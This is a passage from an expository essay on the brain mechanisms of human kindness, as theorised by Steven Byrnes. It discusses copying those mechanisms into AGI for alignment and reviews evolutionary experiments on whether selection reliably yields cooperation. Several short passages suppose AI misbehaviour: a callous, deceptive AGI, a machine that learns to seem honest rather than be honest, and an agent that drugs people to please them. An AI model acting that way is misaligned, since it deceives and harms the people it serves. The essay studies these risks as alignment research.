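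The adjustment might not have to be large. One commenter proposed measuring it by how many people you would have to search through to find one who was kind enough. Another guessed that, at worst, one person in a billion could be trusted never to abuse weaker beings. Picking out one person in a billion takes about thirty bits of selection, far fewer than the thousands Kwa hoped to get from breeding simulated beings. The one-in-a-billion guess isn't based on data, and even if thirty bits were enough, we still wouldn't know which settings to change. Still, the estimate illustrates why someone might prefer to start from the human design.

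### A part that learns and a part that steers

Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes how Byrnes, a former physicist, recasts the whole brain as two interacting systems.

The learning subsystem includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. In Byrnes's theory, it starts without content, like a neural network with random connections, and acquires all its concepts from experience. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes specify its circuits in detail, and these circuits supply the rewards from which the rest of the brain learns, as the reward function does for an artificial agent.

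Hunger shows how the two work together. When the body is short of food, a group of neurons in the hypothalamus produces the feeling of hunger and starts rewarding the cortex for getting food. It also reduces fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain. The learning subsystem has to discover that restaurants lead to food, because these neurons contain no information about restaurants. Once it has, a hungry person wants to go to one.

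In *Symbol Grounding and Human Social Instincts*, Byrnes argues that social drives have the same structure. His main example is the wish for others to like and admire us. Children crave admiration from a very young age, even when it brings them nothing else. Adults would be more pleased to learn that a film star secretly admired them than that an obscure official did, even if the official could help them more. People also differ greatly in how much they want admiration, as they do in their sensitivity to hunger and pain. Byrnes takes this as evidence of an innate drive. He adds that studies of rodents have traced some social behaviour to particular groups of neurons in the hypothalamus.

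### How can a fixed circuit respond to a learned idea?

When you learn that a friend is in pain, your idea of her is a pattern of activity in the cortex that formed over years of acquaintance. The genes that built your steering subsystem could not have specified which neurons would come to represent her. A fixed circuit has no labels for the enormous collection of entries in the cortex, which Byrnes compares to "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823", yet one of these patterns has to trigger sympathy.

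Researchers call this the symbol grounding problem. More learning alone can't solve it, because a learning process needs some signal of when it has made the right connection. Byrnes gives the example of an acquaintance called Rita, whose remark about politics implies that she thinks you are stupid. The sound of her words doesn't mark them as an insult, but they hurt as soon as you understand them.

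Goslings solve an easier version of the problem. Between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, they become attached to a conspicuous nearby object, which is nearly always their mother but can be a boot or a box. Byrnes suggests that a crude innate detector responds to anything vaguely like a mother, and that its signal trains a predictor circuit to recognise what the gosling is looking at. When this critical period ends, the training stops for good. The predictor's output runs to a fixed place in the steering subsystem, which can now reward the gosling for staying close to that particular object.

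The gosling only has to recognise how something looks. Sympathy is harder because the steering subsystem has to register what someone else is feeling.

### Reading another person's feelings

The solution Byrnes proposed in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) begins with innate detectors for the rough cues the brain uses to recognise people, such as faces and voices. Any of them can turn on a signal in the steering subsystem that roughly means "I am thinking of a person".

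Predictors then extend this signal to situations the detectors can't cover. People who fear spiders get nervous when told that one is behind them. Byrnes attributes this to a predictor that has learned which thoughts tend to accompany the brainstem's reaction to a visible spider and can trigger that reaction by itself. Similarly, the signal for a person can come on when you just think of a friend.

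The brain also has to control what the predictors learn. If a spider appears while you are daydreaming about a singer, a simple learning rule might teach you to fear the singer. Byrnes thinks the brainstem prevents this by forcing your attention onto the spider, and by letting the predictor learn only while you attend to what you see.

The last step applies this control of attention to feelings. Normally, the parts of the cortex that represent feelings must match your own body's state. When you notice another person, the steering subsystem breaks this link for a fraction of a second, and your representation of feelings settles into whatever best fits the person you are looking at. A predictor that has learned from your own feelings reads this representation and passes the result to the steering subsystem. Because the signal for a person is on, the steering subsystem can treat the feeling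 as someone else's.

Byrnes calls this a "transient empathetic simulation". It is quick and involuntary, and unlike ordinary empathy it isn't necessarily kind, because schadenfreude also requires noticing that someone is suffering. Whether the other person's pain feels bad or good depends on a setting that ranges from friend to enemy. Good experiences with someone probably move it towards friend. The strength of the reaction depends on how alert the encounter makes you, which reflects how much seems to be at stake. You may like your neighbour and your boss equally but react more strongly to your boss's moods.

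Leaving out many details, the resulting reward is

reward = *f* × *a* × *p*

where *p* is how good or bad the other person seems to feel, *a* is your alertness, and *f* is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. If a friend's pain counts as −3, with *a* at 2 and *f* at 1, the reward is −6. The same pain in an enemy, with *f* at −1, gives +6. If you hardly notice the person and *a* is only 0.1, the reward for a friend's pain is −0.3.

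Byrnes is very confident about the division into two subsystems, the innate detectors and the predictors. He feels fairly good about the account of attention, but calls the circuit that combines these parts speculative and "oversimplified at best". Nobody has identified the neurons that would distinguish friends from enemies.

### Does empathy need special machinery?

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that empathy might not need a special brain circuit. A brain learns to predict which situations will be good or bad for it. Another person's injury resembles one's own, so the same prediction should make seeing it feel bad. If so, an AI that learned to predict rewards might acquire some empathy without anyone designing that in.

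Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that the two situations are not very similar, and that brains easily learn to feel differently about similar things, as when someone likes feta but dislikes tofu. A child who winces when another child falls feels no pain of their own, so an ordinary learning process would correct the wince as a mistaken prediction.

*Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) describes the same problem with spiders. If the brain punished you only while a spider was in view, you would learn to escape the punishment by closing your eyes. To prevent this, the punishment has to continue while you believe the spider is there. Byrnes therefore thinks that predictors must feed into the reward function, so that a thought can produce a real reward or punishment. The brain must also stop the predictors from learning at certain moments, because otherwise they would learn to tell other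 people's pain from your own, and sympathy would fade.

The disagreement affects how much developers would have to build. On Millidge's account, learning would probably produce some empathy as a by-product. Byrnes's account implies that an agent built without the special machinery would probably understand other people's pain but not mind it.

### Sympathy reward and approval reward

Byrnes divides the output of his proposed circuit into four kinds of reward, depending on whether you see the other person as a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about you.

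| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy reward: you want them to be happy | Approval reward: you want them to think well of you |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation reward: you want to pick a fight |

According to Byrnes, the same circuit produces both compassion and a wish for admiration because it often fires when someone looks you in the eye or calls your name. At those moments, the other person is nearly always thinking about you. If they seem pleased, you get a reward, and after many such moments you want them to be pleased with you in particular.

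Suppose Nadia is daydreaming about a holiday when her friend Tom slips on the ice and cries out. Her brainstem reacts to the cry and turns on the signal for a person, and her attention jumps to Tom. For an instant, her brain stops matching its representation of feelings to her own body. What she knows about ice and falls brings up the idea of pain. A predictor that learned from her own injuries passes this on to the steering subsystem, which registers that Tom is suffering. He is a friend, so she gets a negative reward.

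The thought of Tom lying there is now unpleasant, and the thought of him back on his feet is appealing. Nadia knows from experience that helping people usually makes them feel better, so she wants to help him. When he looks up gratefully, the same circuit gives her a positive reward, this time for his feelings about her. That evening she remembers his sore wrist. Tom is no longer in front of her, but the thought of him makes her predictors turn the signal on again, and she feels uneasy until she calls to ask how he is.

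If Byrnes is right, Nadia wants Tom to feel better without working out what he might do for her in return. That is close to intrinsic concern. But she could also have ended the unpleasant feeling by looking away. Byrnes thinks people often look away, and that approval reward is part of why they don't always, since it is pleasant to imagine others seeing you as compassionate.

In *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes traces much of social life to approval reward, including the desire to help, the pursuit of status and the habit of following norms. Because thoughts can produce rewards, people can enjoy approval by imagining how they look to someone they admire. Byrnes wouldn't be surprised if a typical person did this 10,000 times a day, and he calls the resulting feeling pride. Approval reward also gives people at least a slight reason to follow norms when nobody will find out, because breaking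 them still resembles past occasions when someone found out.

Approval reward has no fixed moral content. Thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds, whom they admire, and ignore forty-year-olds. People tend to take pride in whatever their friends admire, whether that is honesty or ruthlessness. The drive also encourages flattery, blame-shifting and lies that make a person look good. A developer who gave it to a machine would have to decide whose approval the machine should want and make sure it earned that approval honestly.

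Byrnes also uses the theory to explain sociopathy. If some people have unusually low alertness, *a* is small in all their social encounters, so both sympathy and approval are weak. Hunger doesn't depend on *a* in this way and keeps its normal strength, which would explain how someone can have ordinary appetites but hardly any concern for others. Engineers could produce the same effect in a machine by getting one number wrong.

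### Building social instincts into a machine

The brain-like AI that Byrnes studies would be artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could learn and do most of what people can. He distinguishes two ways to make it safe. In the "controlled AGI" path, developers choose a goal, such as designing a better solar cell without harmful side effects, and try to give it to the AI. In the "social-instinct AGI" path, they give the AI drives based on human ones and let its goals develop from these. Their confidence then comes from understanding how the goals arise. Byrnes recommends researching both, partly because nobody knows whether either is feasible, but he is more optimistic about social instincts, which at least exist in nature.

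The drives would have to be combined with suitable experience. Love and firm boundaries work on children because children have innate drives that respond to them. Families have tried raising wolves and chimpanzees the same way, and some of these attempts ended in serious injuries. People often suggest raising an AI in a loving family, but that alone would not supply the drives. David Jilk and colleagues' more careful proposal, from 2017, was to install human-like social drives first and then raise the machine in a family. Byrnes thinks this would probably work as an upbringing, though he doubts that a family is necessary. He also points out that a machine that keeps learning will spend most of its life in the outside world, which developers can't design.

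Byrnes describes two arguments that such a machine would be safe. One is that the machine lies within the human range in every respect, so whatever we know about people applies to it too. This argument would be easy to make and reliable, because it could draw on everything people have learned about one another. It would not require anyone to know why people turn out as they do.

The other argument is that researchers understand how innate drives and experience combine to form moral feelings, so they can predict what a new combination will produce. Byrnes calls this "hard & fraught" and says it would take a whole textbook nobody has written.

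Byrnes thinks only the harder argument will be available. An AGI probably won't grow up with a human body in a human community. It may have ten times as many simulated neurons as a human brain has real ones, and nobody knows how that would affect its motives. Researchers are also unlikely to copy the social instincts completely. He suggests they might realistically hope to understand the 20% of the circuitry that accounts for 80% of human social behaviour. Looking inside the machine and testing it in a closed environment would help, but he doubts they would be enough on their own.

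This weakens the argument from billions of successful childhoods. Those childhoods are evidence about human drives in human bodies and societies, and they are weaker evidence about a machine the more it differs from a person. Deliberate improvements create the same difficulty. Nobody has raised a child with no capacity for spite and twice the normal compassion, so designers who chose those settings would have no human examples of the result. Byrnes mentions that a machine that never felt spite might fail to recognise it in people, because in his theory people recognise an emotion in others with predictors trained on their own feelings. He suggests that designers might have to include a little spite, perhaps only during training, or find another way for the machine to recognise it.

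### Byrnes's view in 2026

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes imagines that a research group has already built a brain-like AGI that is callous and deceptive. Other groups are close behind, and the developers ask him what code to write. He still considers the choice of reward function "by far our most important intervention point". He would keep versions of sympathy reward and approval reward and leave out the two rewards that concern enemies.

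Sympathy reward alone would be dangerous, because it makes an agent want people to feel pleasure. A powerful agent with no other aim might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. In humans, approval reward counteracts this, because people take pride in respecting what others want and in following shared norms. The two have to be balanced, since sympathy overwhelms everything else if it is too strong and has no effect if it is too weak. Byrnes thinks there must be a range of good settings in between, but he doesn't know where.

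Byrnes also worries that pride in good behaviour might depend on some chance of getting caught, which a superintelligent machine could remove. He presents the question as a debate between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist points out that when Byrnes feels tempted to lie, he pictures someone catching him. The optimist answers that Byrnes fears this even when the other person wouldn't mind the lie, and that he happily annoys people by disagreeing with them when he is sure he is right. So he seems to care about being honest, and not only about what others think of him. Byrnes concludes that such motives can survive great differences in power, but only if they develop in the right way.

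Byrnes describes two ways someone might come to take pride in knowing about wine. They might admire people who know about wine, or they might love the taste, come to admire others who share their enthusiasm, and so begin to see their own expertise as admirable. He thinks developers should rely mainly on the second route. A machine that starts by wanting a particular person's approval will probably learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest, because that person's immediate reaction depends on how honest it seems. A machine that hates being confused and delights in understanding things might instead come to take pride in finding out the truth and sharing it.

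This leads to the plan Byrnes currently prefers, a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI" that would read widely, work out how the world could protect itself from dangerous AI, and explain the options to people without taking control. He admits the idea appeals to him partly because it resembles his own temperament. He also says of the plan, "I hate it and expect it to fail", but thinks the alternatives are worse.

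Developers would first have to find the machine's concepts of human emotions and connect them to its reward function. Byrnes leans towards letting it watch a lot of video of people, then searching inside it for the concepts it has formed and labelling them. Ordinary image and speech recognition could serve as its innate detectors for people. It would learn to care about approval by talking with people the developers had chosen.

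Developers would also have to decide when, if ever, these reactions should stop changing, as a gosling's attachment does after its first day. Suppose a detector labels some of the machine's statements as honest and others as dishonest, and the machine learns to feel good or bad about them accordingly. If it keeps learning from the detector forever, it may reach situations in which the labels are wrong. If it stops, its understanding of the world will keep changing, and its old reactions may no longer apply to what the developers had in mind. Byrnes finds both options unpleasant but mostly favours continued learning, which is what happens in people.

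Byrnes's pessimist calls the design a convoluted contraption that is likely to break when circumstances change. His optimist finds it encouraging, because nobody would have thought of it without studying humans and there may be a simpler principle behind it. The pessimist's objection is serious, because the plan has to work in a machine far more powerful than any person. In a discussion of *6 reasons why alignment is hard discourse seems alien*, Byrnes wrote that he hoped he had not implied that approval reward would definitely solve the problem. He next wants to study how differences in innate drives produce different personalities, since some people turn out much more honest and considerate than others.

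### Cannell, Sotala and Berg

Cannell, who proposed raising agents in sealed simulations, wants to copy something simpler. He thinks that most innate drives other than empathy hardly matter, and that a general learning system with a few aims, mainly curiosity, altruism and empowerment, explains most of what influential people do. Empowerment means the ability to achieve whatever goals one may come to have. The "LOVE" in the name of his proposal stands for "learning others' values or empowerment". An agent that wanted to increase people's empowerment would not need to know exactly what made them happy. It would also have a reason not to drug them, because drugged people can achieve very little. But people can have many options and still be miserable, so empowerment may be a poor substitute for what they value.

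Kaj Sotala's "preference fulfillment hypothesis" (2023) suggests that we constantly simulate others in order to get along with them, for instance when we guess how a stranger in a shop expects us to behave. Kindness would need only one addition, a reward when the simulation predicts that the other person would like the outcome. An AI that could already predict people well might then need little more than a way to make it value the outcomes it predicts they would like. Because the reward depends on what people want, it would rule out forcing pleasure on those who did not want it. The hypothesis conflicts with Byrnes's theory, in which the steering subsystem can respond to what another person feels but has no direct access to what they think or prefer. An engineer might not face the same limit, but would have to stop the machine from changing people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

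Cameron Berg proposes a research programme more than a particular mechanism. Many plans for safe AI rely on people to judge what a machine does, and so assume that at least some people are trustworthy. In a discussion of his *Alignment via prosocial brain algorithms* (2022), Berg argues that researchers should find out why we trust those people. They could then try to give machines the same brain processes. A critic replied that nobody would put a child or a chimpanzee in charge of an AI, although both have many of the relevant evolved social behaviours. Berg's programme is still possible if the critic is right, but it would be much larger, because researchers would also have to explain what a trustworthy adult has learned since childhood.

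## How repeatable selection for cooperation is in living things

If the pressures behind kindness produced it every time, developers would have little reason to copy its mechanisms. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould doubted that evolution repeats itself so reliably. In 1989 he imagined rewinding the history of life and letting it run again, and he expected a living world utterly unlike ours. He thought nobody could carry out this experiment, but biologists have since done so on a small scale, and separate species that faced similar pressures provide rough natural versions of it.

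### Twelve flasks of bacteria

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single strain. Every day, researchers move a hundredth of each population into fresh liquid containing a little glucose, and every 500 generations they freeze a sample, which they can revive later (Blount 2011, *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*). The experiment restarted in Michigan in September 2025, at 82,000 generations, after a period in Texas (Barrick 2025, *Return of the coli*).

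The twelve populations changed in many of the same ways. All of them came to grow faster on glucose, evolved larger cells, and lost the ability to live on another sugar, ribose. At least three genes changed in every population, although the exact mutations usually differed. Selection had acted on growth in one kind of liquid, and the populations differed much more on foods they had never encountered. After 2,000 generations, their changes in fitness varied a hundred times more on maltose and lactose than on glucose. Like the two hunters who share meat for different reasons, they did about equally well under one set of conditions but differed under others.

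The liquid also contained citrate, about twelve times as much as glucose, because the laboratory used a 1950 recipe that called for it. *E. coli* normally can't take in citrate when oxygen is present, so the bacteria didn't use it. After about 31,500 generations, some bacteria in one population began to live on citrate, and that population soon grew several times larger. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) reports that after more than 65,000 generations, it was still the only one of the twelve populations to have done so.

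The ability to use citrate might have depended on a single, extremely rare mutation that could have happened in any flask at any time, or on a more ordinary mutation that worked only after certain earlier ones. In 2008 Blount and colleagues tested this by reviving frozen bacteria from sixteen points in the population's history and letting them evolve again. Citrate users reappeared only among bacteria from generation 20,000 or later. The researchers found none among 8.4 trillion cells of the original strain, or among 9 trillion cells descended from samples of the first 15,000 generations. So the population's history had made the ability easier to evolve.

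Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, found out more about why citrate use took so long to evolve. They inserted the crucial piece of DNA into bacteria from different dates. It seemed to raise the original strain's fitness by about 1%, but at that stage other mutations improved growth on glucose far more, and bacteria with those mutations would have crowded out any early citrate users. Some of the mutations that spread then made citrate use harmful. It lowered fitness in 11 of 23 later strains, and in five of them by more than 20%. Citrate use could take hold only after further mutations had removed the harm and competition had slowed. A trait can therefore be useful from the start and still fail to evolve because other mutations bring larger short-term gains. Concern for others might face the same obstacle in a population where quicker gains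 are available.

Twelve runs are enough to set rough limits on how reliable a result is. If a trait appears in all twelve, a 95% confidence interval puts its chance of appearing in any one run above 74%. If it appears in only one, the interval runs from 0.2% to 38%. The human species is one success in one run, which is consistent with any chance above 2.5%. Even that lower limit is too generous, because nobody would be asking about human kindness if the run had failed.

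These chances apply only to the conditions of the experiment. Other microbiologists later used similar liquids but selected more directly for growth on citrate, and isolated 46 citrate-using mutants, some in as few as 12 generations. This supports the hope that designers could make a rare outcome common by selecting for it. But citrate users are easy to recognise, because they turn the flask cloudy. Designers who wanted to select for intrinsic concern would need an equally clear sign of it.

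Repeatability also depends on the starting point. Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 laboratory experiments and found that populations under the same conditions usually evolved in broadly the same direction. The similarity was greatest in fitness, weaker in the traits and genes behind it, and tended to weaken the longer the populations had evolved apart. In nature, *Anolis* lizards on four Caribbean islands repeatedly evolved the same few body types from closely related ancestors. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, both dig grubs out of dead wood, but a woodpecker uses its beak and an aye-aye uses its teeth and a long, thin finger. Soares similarly claims that very different minds could do the job that kindness did for human ancestors.

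### Wade's beetles

Bacteria in a flask of glucose are mainly under pressure to grow, but in the 1970s the biologist Michael Wade put red flour beetles under a social selection pressure by selecting whole populations instead of individuals. Each round began with 48 populations of sixteen adults. Wade let them breed for 37 days and then counted the adults. In one treatment he started the next round with beetles from the largest populations, and in another with beetles from the smallest. In a third, every population founded one successor, so selection acted only within populations.

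*The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* reports that by the ninth round, populations averaged 178 beetles in the first treatment and 20 in the second. In the third treatment, the average fell from over 200 to about 50.

Cannibalism accounts for part of this. Flour beetles eat the eggs and pupae of their own species. A cannibal gets a meal and removes competitors, so selection within a population can favour cannibalism even as the population shrinks. Wade selected against cannibalism when he bred from the largest populations and for it when he bred from the smallest, and the beetles in the latter populations ate more of one another's young. Such differences can be stable once they arise. Giray, Luyten and colleagues (2001), in *Physiological Bases of Genetic Differences in Cannibalism Behavior*, studied strains of a related beetle that had kept high or low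 rates of cannibalism for over twenty years without further selection.

Yudkowsky has used Wade's experiment as a warning. Some biologists once supposed that selection between groups would lead animals to have fewer young when food was short. Wade selected for small populations and got beetles that ate the young instead. A commenter in *Are we really still beating up on group selectionism here, Eliezer?* replies that the experiment proves group selection works, since the populations did become small. Both points are correct, because Wade got the population size he selected for, but through cannibalism rather than through beetles having fewer young.

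### Muir's hens

Hens kept together often peck one another, sometimes to death, which is why many farmers trim their beaks. *The genetic architecture of socially-affected traits* cites death rates of 22 to 37% among crossbred hens with intact beaks, compared with 2 to 3% among trimmed hens of the same crosses.

In the 1980s the geneticist William Muir began breeding hens that could live together without beak trimming. He put each family of half-sisters in a shared cage and recorded how long the hens survived and how many eggs they laid. He then bred from all the hens in the successful cages and none in the others. In 1996 he reported how the line had changed within a few generations.

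| Over one year | Early generation | Later generation |
|---|---|---|
| Hens that died | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen placed in the cage | 91 | 237 |

Most of the extra eggs came from hens staying alive. Average survival roughly doubled, while the laying rate of living hens rose by about a third.

Selecting the best individual hens from the same original stock had the opposite effect. The birds pecked out one another's feathers and more of them died, as Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013) recall in *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail*.

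Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, explain how this can happen. A hen's genes affect her own output by some amount *D* and the output of each cage-mate by some amount *S*. In a cage of *n* hens, her genes change the total by

*T* = *D* + (*n* − 1)*S*

Suppose nine hens share a cage, and a bully's genes give her 20 extra eggs a year but make each of the other eight lay 5 fewer. Her *D* is 20 and her *T* is 20 − 40, or −20. A breeder who looks at individual records will choose her because she lays more than her neighbours. If her daughters fill a cage, each gains 20 eggs from her own genes but loses 40 because of her sisters' genes, so a breeder who looks at cage totals will reject them. Effects on neighbours can be large in practice. In hens with intact beaks, *The genetic architecture of socially-affected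 traits* attributes 33 to 76% of the heritable variation in survival time to cage-mates' genes.

Muir and colleagues also tested how much the results of selection depend on which animals live together. They bred two lines of quail for body weight, keeping sixteen birds to a cage and choosing parents by the same method in both. The lines differed only in their cagemates, which were half-siblings in one line and birds from different families in the other. Over seventeen rounds of selection, weight rose by an average of 1.30 grams a round among the relatives, ten times the 0.13 grams in the other line. Mortality was 6.6% among the relatives and 8.5% among the rest. When relatives live together, a bird that harms its neighbours harms others with many of the same genes, so its family ends up with a poorer record.

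### Why the beetles and the hens turned out differently

Wade and Muir both selected whole groups, so group selection alone does not explain why the hens became more peaceful. Muir selected cages for egg output, which fell when a hen killed a cage-mate. When Wade selected small beetle populations, beetles that ate their neighbours' young helped keep their population small. His beetles became more or less cannibalistic depending on which populations he chose.

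In both experiments the animals already varied in how much they harmed one another, and selection could use this variation to improve the score quickly. Group selection seems dependable. ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* reports that the biologist Charles Goodnight reviewed the laboratory experiments on it and concluded that it had been effective in every one. But even if group selection works every time, we can't tell from that which behaviour will produce the result.

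Muir's hens are probably the best evidence from biology that a breeder can quickly and deliberately make animals much less dangerous to one another. The experiment measured deaths and eggs, so it can't show that the hens became kind. A placid hen raises her cage's score as much as an affectionate one. The experiment also concerned only how hens treated other hens, since how they treated people had no effect on the score.

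### Ants, bees and naked mole-rats

Breeders can choose what to reward. In the wild, many species have faced pressure to cooperate and have responded in very different ways.

Ant and honeybee workers mostly raise the queen's young instead of their own. Relatedness is part of the reason. Males in these species develop from unfertilised eggs and pass on all their genes to each daughter, so full sisters share three quarters of their genes instead of half. But a honeybee queen mates with a dozen or more males, so most of her workers are half-sisters. If twelve males father equal numbers of workers, average relatedness between workers falls to about 0.29.

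Much of the cooperation in a beehive depends on policing. Workers can lay unfertilised eggs, which would become males. A worker shares a quarter of her genes with the queen's sons but, if the queen has mated with twelve males, only about 0.15 with another worker's sons. Honeybee workers eat each other's eggs and leave the queen's alone, which passes on more of their own genes. Tom Wenseleers and Francis Ratnieks compared honeybees and nine species of wasp in 2006. They found that fewer workers tried to reproduce in species where other workers or the queen destroyed more of the workers' eggs, so much of what looks like devotion to the colony is a response to enforcement.

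Some ants do things that would look like concern in a person. When Elise Nowbahari and colleagues tied an ant under sand with a nylon thread in 2009, its nestmates dug away the sand and bit at the thread. They did not do this for an ant from another colony or for an anaesthetised nestmate. African Matabele ants carry injured nestmates home from raids on termites and treat their wounds. The injured ant releases a chemical that sets off the rescue. This help suits the victim's situation, but a fixed response to a signal would explain it, and there is no good evidence that an ant cares how another ant fares. *Human Values Are Contingent* suggests that species with insect-like family ties might cooperate closely without any general fellow feeling, and these colonies fit that suggestion.

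Naked mole-rats live in a similar way, although they are mammals. A colony of several dozen animals digs tunnels together under the deserts of East Africa, and usually only one female, the queen, has young. The workers are often closely inbred, so they have a large genetic stake in her offspring. The queen also shoves the others, and her dominance keeps other females from breeding. When she dies, several of them may fight for her place, sometimes to the death. The workers cooperate to dig, guard the colony and care for pups, but relatedness and the queen's dominance are enough to explain this, so it isn't evidence that they care about one another. Mole-rats also nurse their young, so their aggression shows that mammalian parenthood and a strong pressure to cooperate do not guarantee gentle relations among adults.

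### Vampire bats

Vampire bats live on blood and can starve after about three days without a meal. A bat that has fed will often regurgitate blood for a hungry companion. Gerald Wilkinson described this in 1984 as an example of reciprocity. In a later experiment, Wilkinson and Gerald Carter kept bats hungry for a night and recorded who fed them. The amount of food a bat had received from another predicted how much it gave in return far better than kinship did. Carter and colleagues reported in 2020 that bats who began as strangers groomed each other before they shared food, possibly out of caution.

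This is strong evidence that unrelated bats cooperate, but ambiguous evidence that they care about one another. Donors started the feeding more often than recipients did, so they weren't just giving in to begging. In another experiment, bats gave more food after a dose of oxytocin, a hormone that helps mammals bond with their young and with one another. A bat might therefore feed a companion out of something like attachment, without keeping track of favours. But none of the experiments shows whether it wants the other bat to be well or just has an urge to feed a familiar one.

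### Chimpanzees and bonobos

Chimpanzees and bonobos separated less than two million years ago, and both live in large groups of males and females who know one another well. In 2014, Michael Wilson and colleagues compiled records of killings from eighteen chimpanzee communities and four bonobo communities. They counted 152 killings by chimpanzees that researchers had observed, inferred or suspected, and one suspected killing by bonobos. Even allowing for the smaller number of bonobo communities, the two species have gone from very similar starting points to quite different levels of deadly violence.

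Maud Mouginot and colleagues found in 2024 that male bonobos behaved aggressively towards other males nearly three times as often as male chimpanzees did. Chimpanzees more often attacked in groups, which makes an attack more dangerous. How the two species rank for aggression therefore depends on whether one counts fights or deaths.

Both species give better evidence of concern than ants or mole-rats do. After a fight, a bystander will sometimes console the victim by embracing or grooming it. Orlaith Fraser and colleagues found in 2008 that chimpanzees who were consoled showed fewer signs of stress. Felix Warneken and colleagues found in 2007 that chimpanzees will also hand a person an out-of-reach object without being rewarded. But in 2005, Joan Silk and colleagues let chimpanzees choose between food for themselves alone and the same food plus a portion for a companion, and they chose the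 shared option no more often when a companion was present than when none was. Chimpanzees may respond to visible need or distress but ignore a chance to do good when nothing draws their attention to it.

### Animals that raise one another's young

In a cooperative breeder, adults other than the parents help to feed, carry or guard the young. About one bird species in eleven breeds this way, as do meerkats, marmosets and tamarins (the last two are small South American monkeys). Human mothers also depend on a lot of help, and the anthropologist Sarah Hrdy has argued that this dependence shaped our interest in what others feel and want.

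Judith Burkart and colleagues tested the link between shared care of young and helping others in 2014 with fifteen primate species, including human children. An individual could move a tray to bring food within reach of its group, but got none itself. The best predictor of how often a species did this was how much care its young received from animals other than the mother. Brain size and the strength of social bonds predicted it less well. The pattern also appears in azure-winged magpies, which breed cooperatively and pass food to group members that haven't begged for it.

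If helping to raise young produces generosity in monkeys, humans and birds, it may be one of the more repeatable selection pressures for cooperation. The monkeys give without prompting or immediate return, which goes beyond reciprocity. However, an adult with a strong urge to feed others might behave the same way whether or not it cared about them. The same system of shared care may also lead to infanticide in unusually generous species. A helper is more useful to a breeding female if it has no young of its own, and dominant female meerkats and marmosets sometimes kill the infants of their subordinates.

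### How many separate cases are there?

Cooperation has evolved many times. Colonies with workers that rarely or never breed have arisen more than a dozen times, in animals including insects, shrimps and mole-rats, so cooperation was not a fluke of human history. It is much harder to establish how many times concern for others has evolved.

Counts of this kind have been disputed elsewhere in biology. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris thinks evolution is largely predictable. In *Evolution* (2010), he points to striking cases such as the rotating tails that bacteria and archaea use to swim, which evolved separately in these two branches of microscopic life. Blount objects that Conway Morris collected his cases informally, without a fair way of estimating how common convergence is. The biologist Geerat Vermeij was more systematic, listing 78 major innovations in the history of life and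 concluding that 55 had evolved more than once. But Blount thinks that Vermeij, too, used a loose standard of independence. Two lineages can evolve similar organs separately and still build them with genes inherited from the same ancestor.

Concern for others raises both problems. Abrantes and colleagues' list of elephants, dolphins, whales and humans contains three or four cases, depending on which whales they meant, because dolphins are a kind of whale. These animals are also all mammals, so they inherited much the same hormones and brain structures for caring for their young.

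A standard statistical formula shows how much this overlap matters. If the outcomes of *n* cases have an average correlation of *ρ*, they give about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent cases. Four unrelated cases, with *ρ* at 0, count as four. If *ρ* is 0.5, they count as 1.6. Ten such cases would count as only 1.8, and no number of them could count as more than two. Nobody knows the true correlation between elephants and humans, but the formula shows why adding one more affectionate mammal to the list changes little.

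Consolation illustrates what mammals share. In 2016 James Burkett and colleagues separated pairs of prairie voles and gave one of each pair mild electric shocks. When the pair reunited, the other vole groomed its distressed partner more than usual, and its own stress hormones rose to match. The grooming stopped when the researchers blocked oxytocin in one part of the brain. The experiment is some of the best evidence of a concern-like response in any animal because it identified part of the mechanism. Oxytocin also prompts maternal care in many mammals, which suggests that consolation evolved from that care.

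Even so, the inheritance was not enough by itself. Meadow voles are close relatives of prairie voles and also nurse their young, but they did not console their partners. Prairie voles form lasting pairs and raise their pups together, while meadow voles mostly live apart. The contrast suggests that social life contributes something, and that selection can produce concern fairly readily when mammalian machinery is already there.

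Ravens may be the most informative case, because their last common ancestor with mammals lived over 300 million years ago. Orlaith Fraser and Thomas Bugnyar reported in 2010 that raven bystanders sat with, preened or touched the victims of fights, especially after intense fights and when they already had a close bond with the victim. Ravens do not nurse, but pairs raise their chicks together, and like mammals they have a hormone of the oxytocin family. In 2023 Ibukun Akinrinade and colleagues showed that zebrafish need oxytocin to catch fear from other zebrafish. Catching another fish's fear falls well short of caring about it, but the experiment suggests that ravens and mammals both inherited some of the machinery for responding to others' distress, rather than evolving all of it separately.

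A list of successes also leaves out the failures, the lineages that came under similar pressure but didn't evolve concern. If four lineages evolved it, the pressure looks reliable if only five came under it, but not if forty did. Nobody has counted them, and it would be hard to decide which species to include. Ants, honeybees and naked mole-rats would be strong candidates for the failures, since their members depend on one another at least as much as elephants do. Biologists are also more likely to look for grief, and to recognise it, in an elephant than in a wasp.

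So far, the evidence suggests that pressure to cooperate often produces cooperation, but that it has produced signs of concern for others mainly in animals that already cared for their young and could recognise one another as individuals. The starting point may therefore matter as much as the pressure for artificial agents. Agents that began with random connections would have nothing like the attachment between a mother and her infant for selection to extend to others. Under the same pressure, they might come to cooperate more like an ant colony than a family of elephants.

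## What selection on artificial agents has produced

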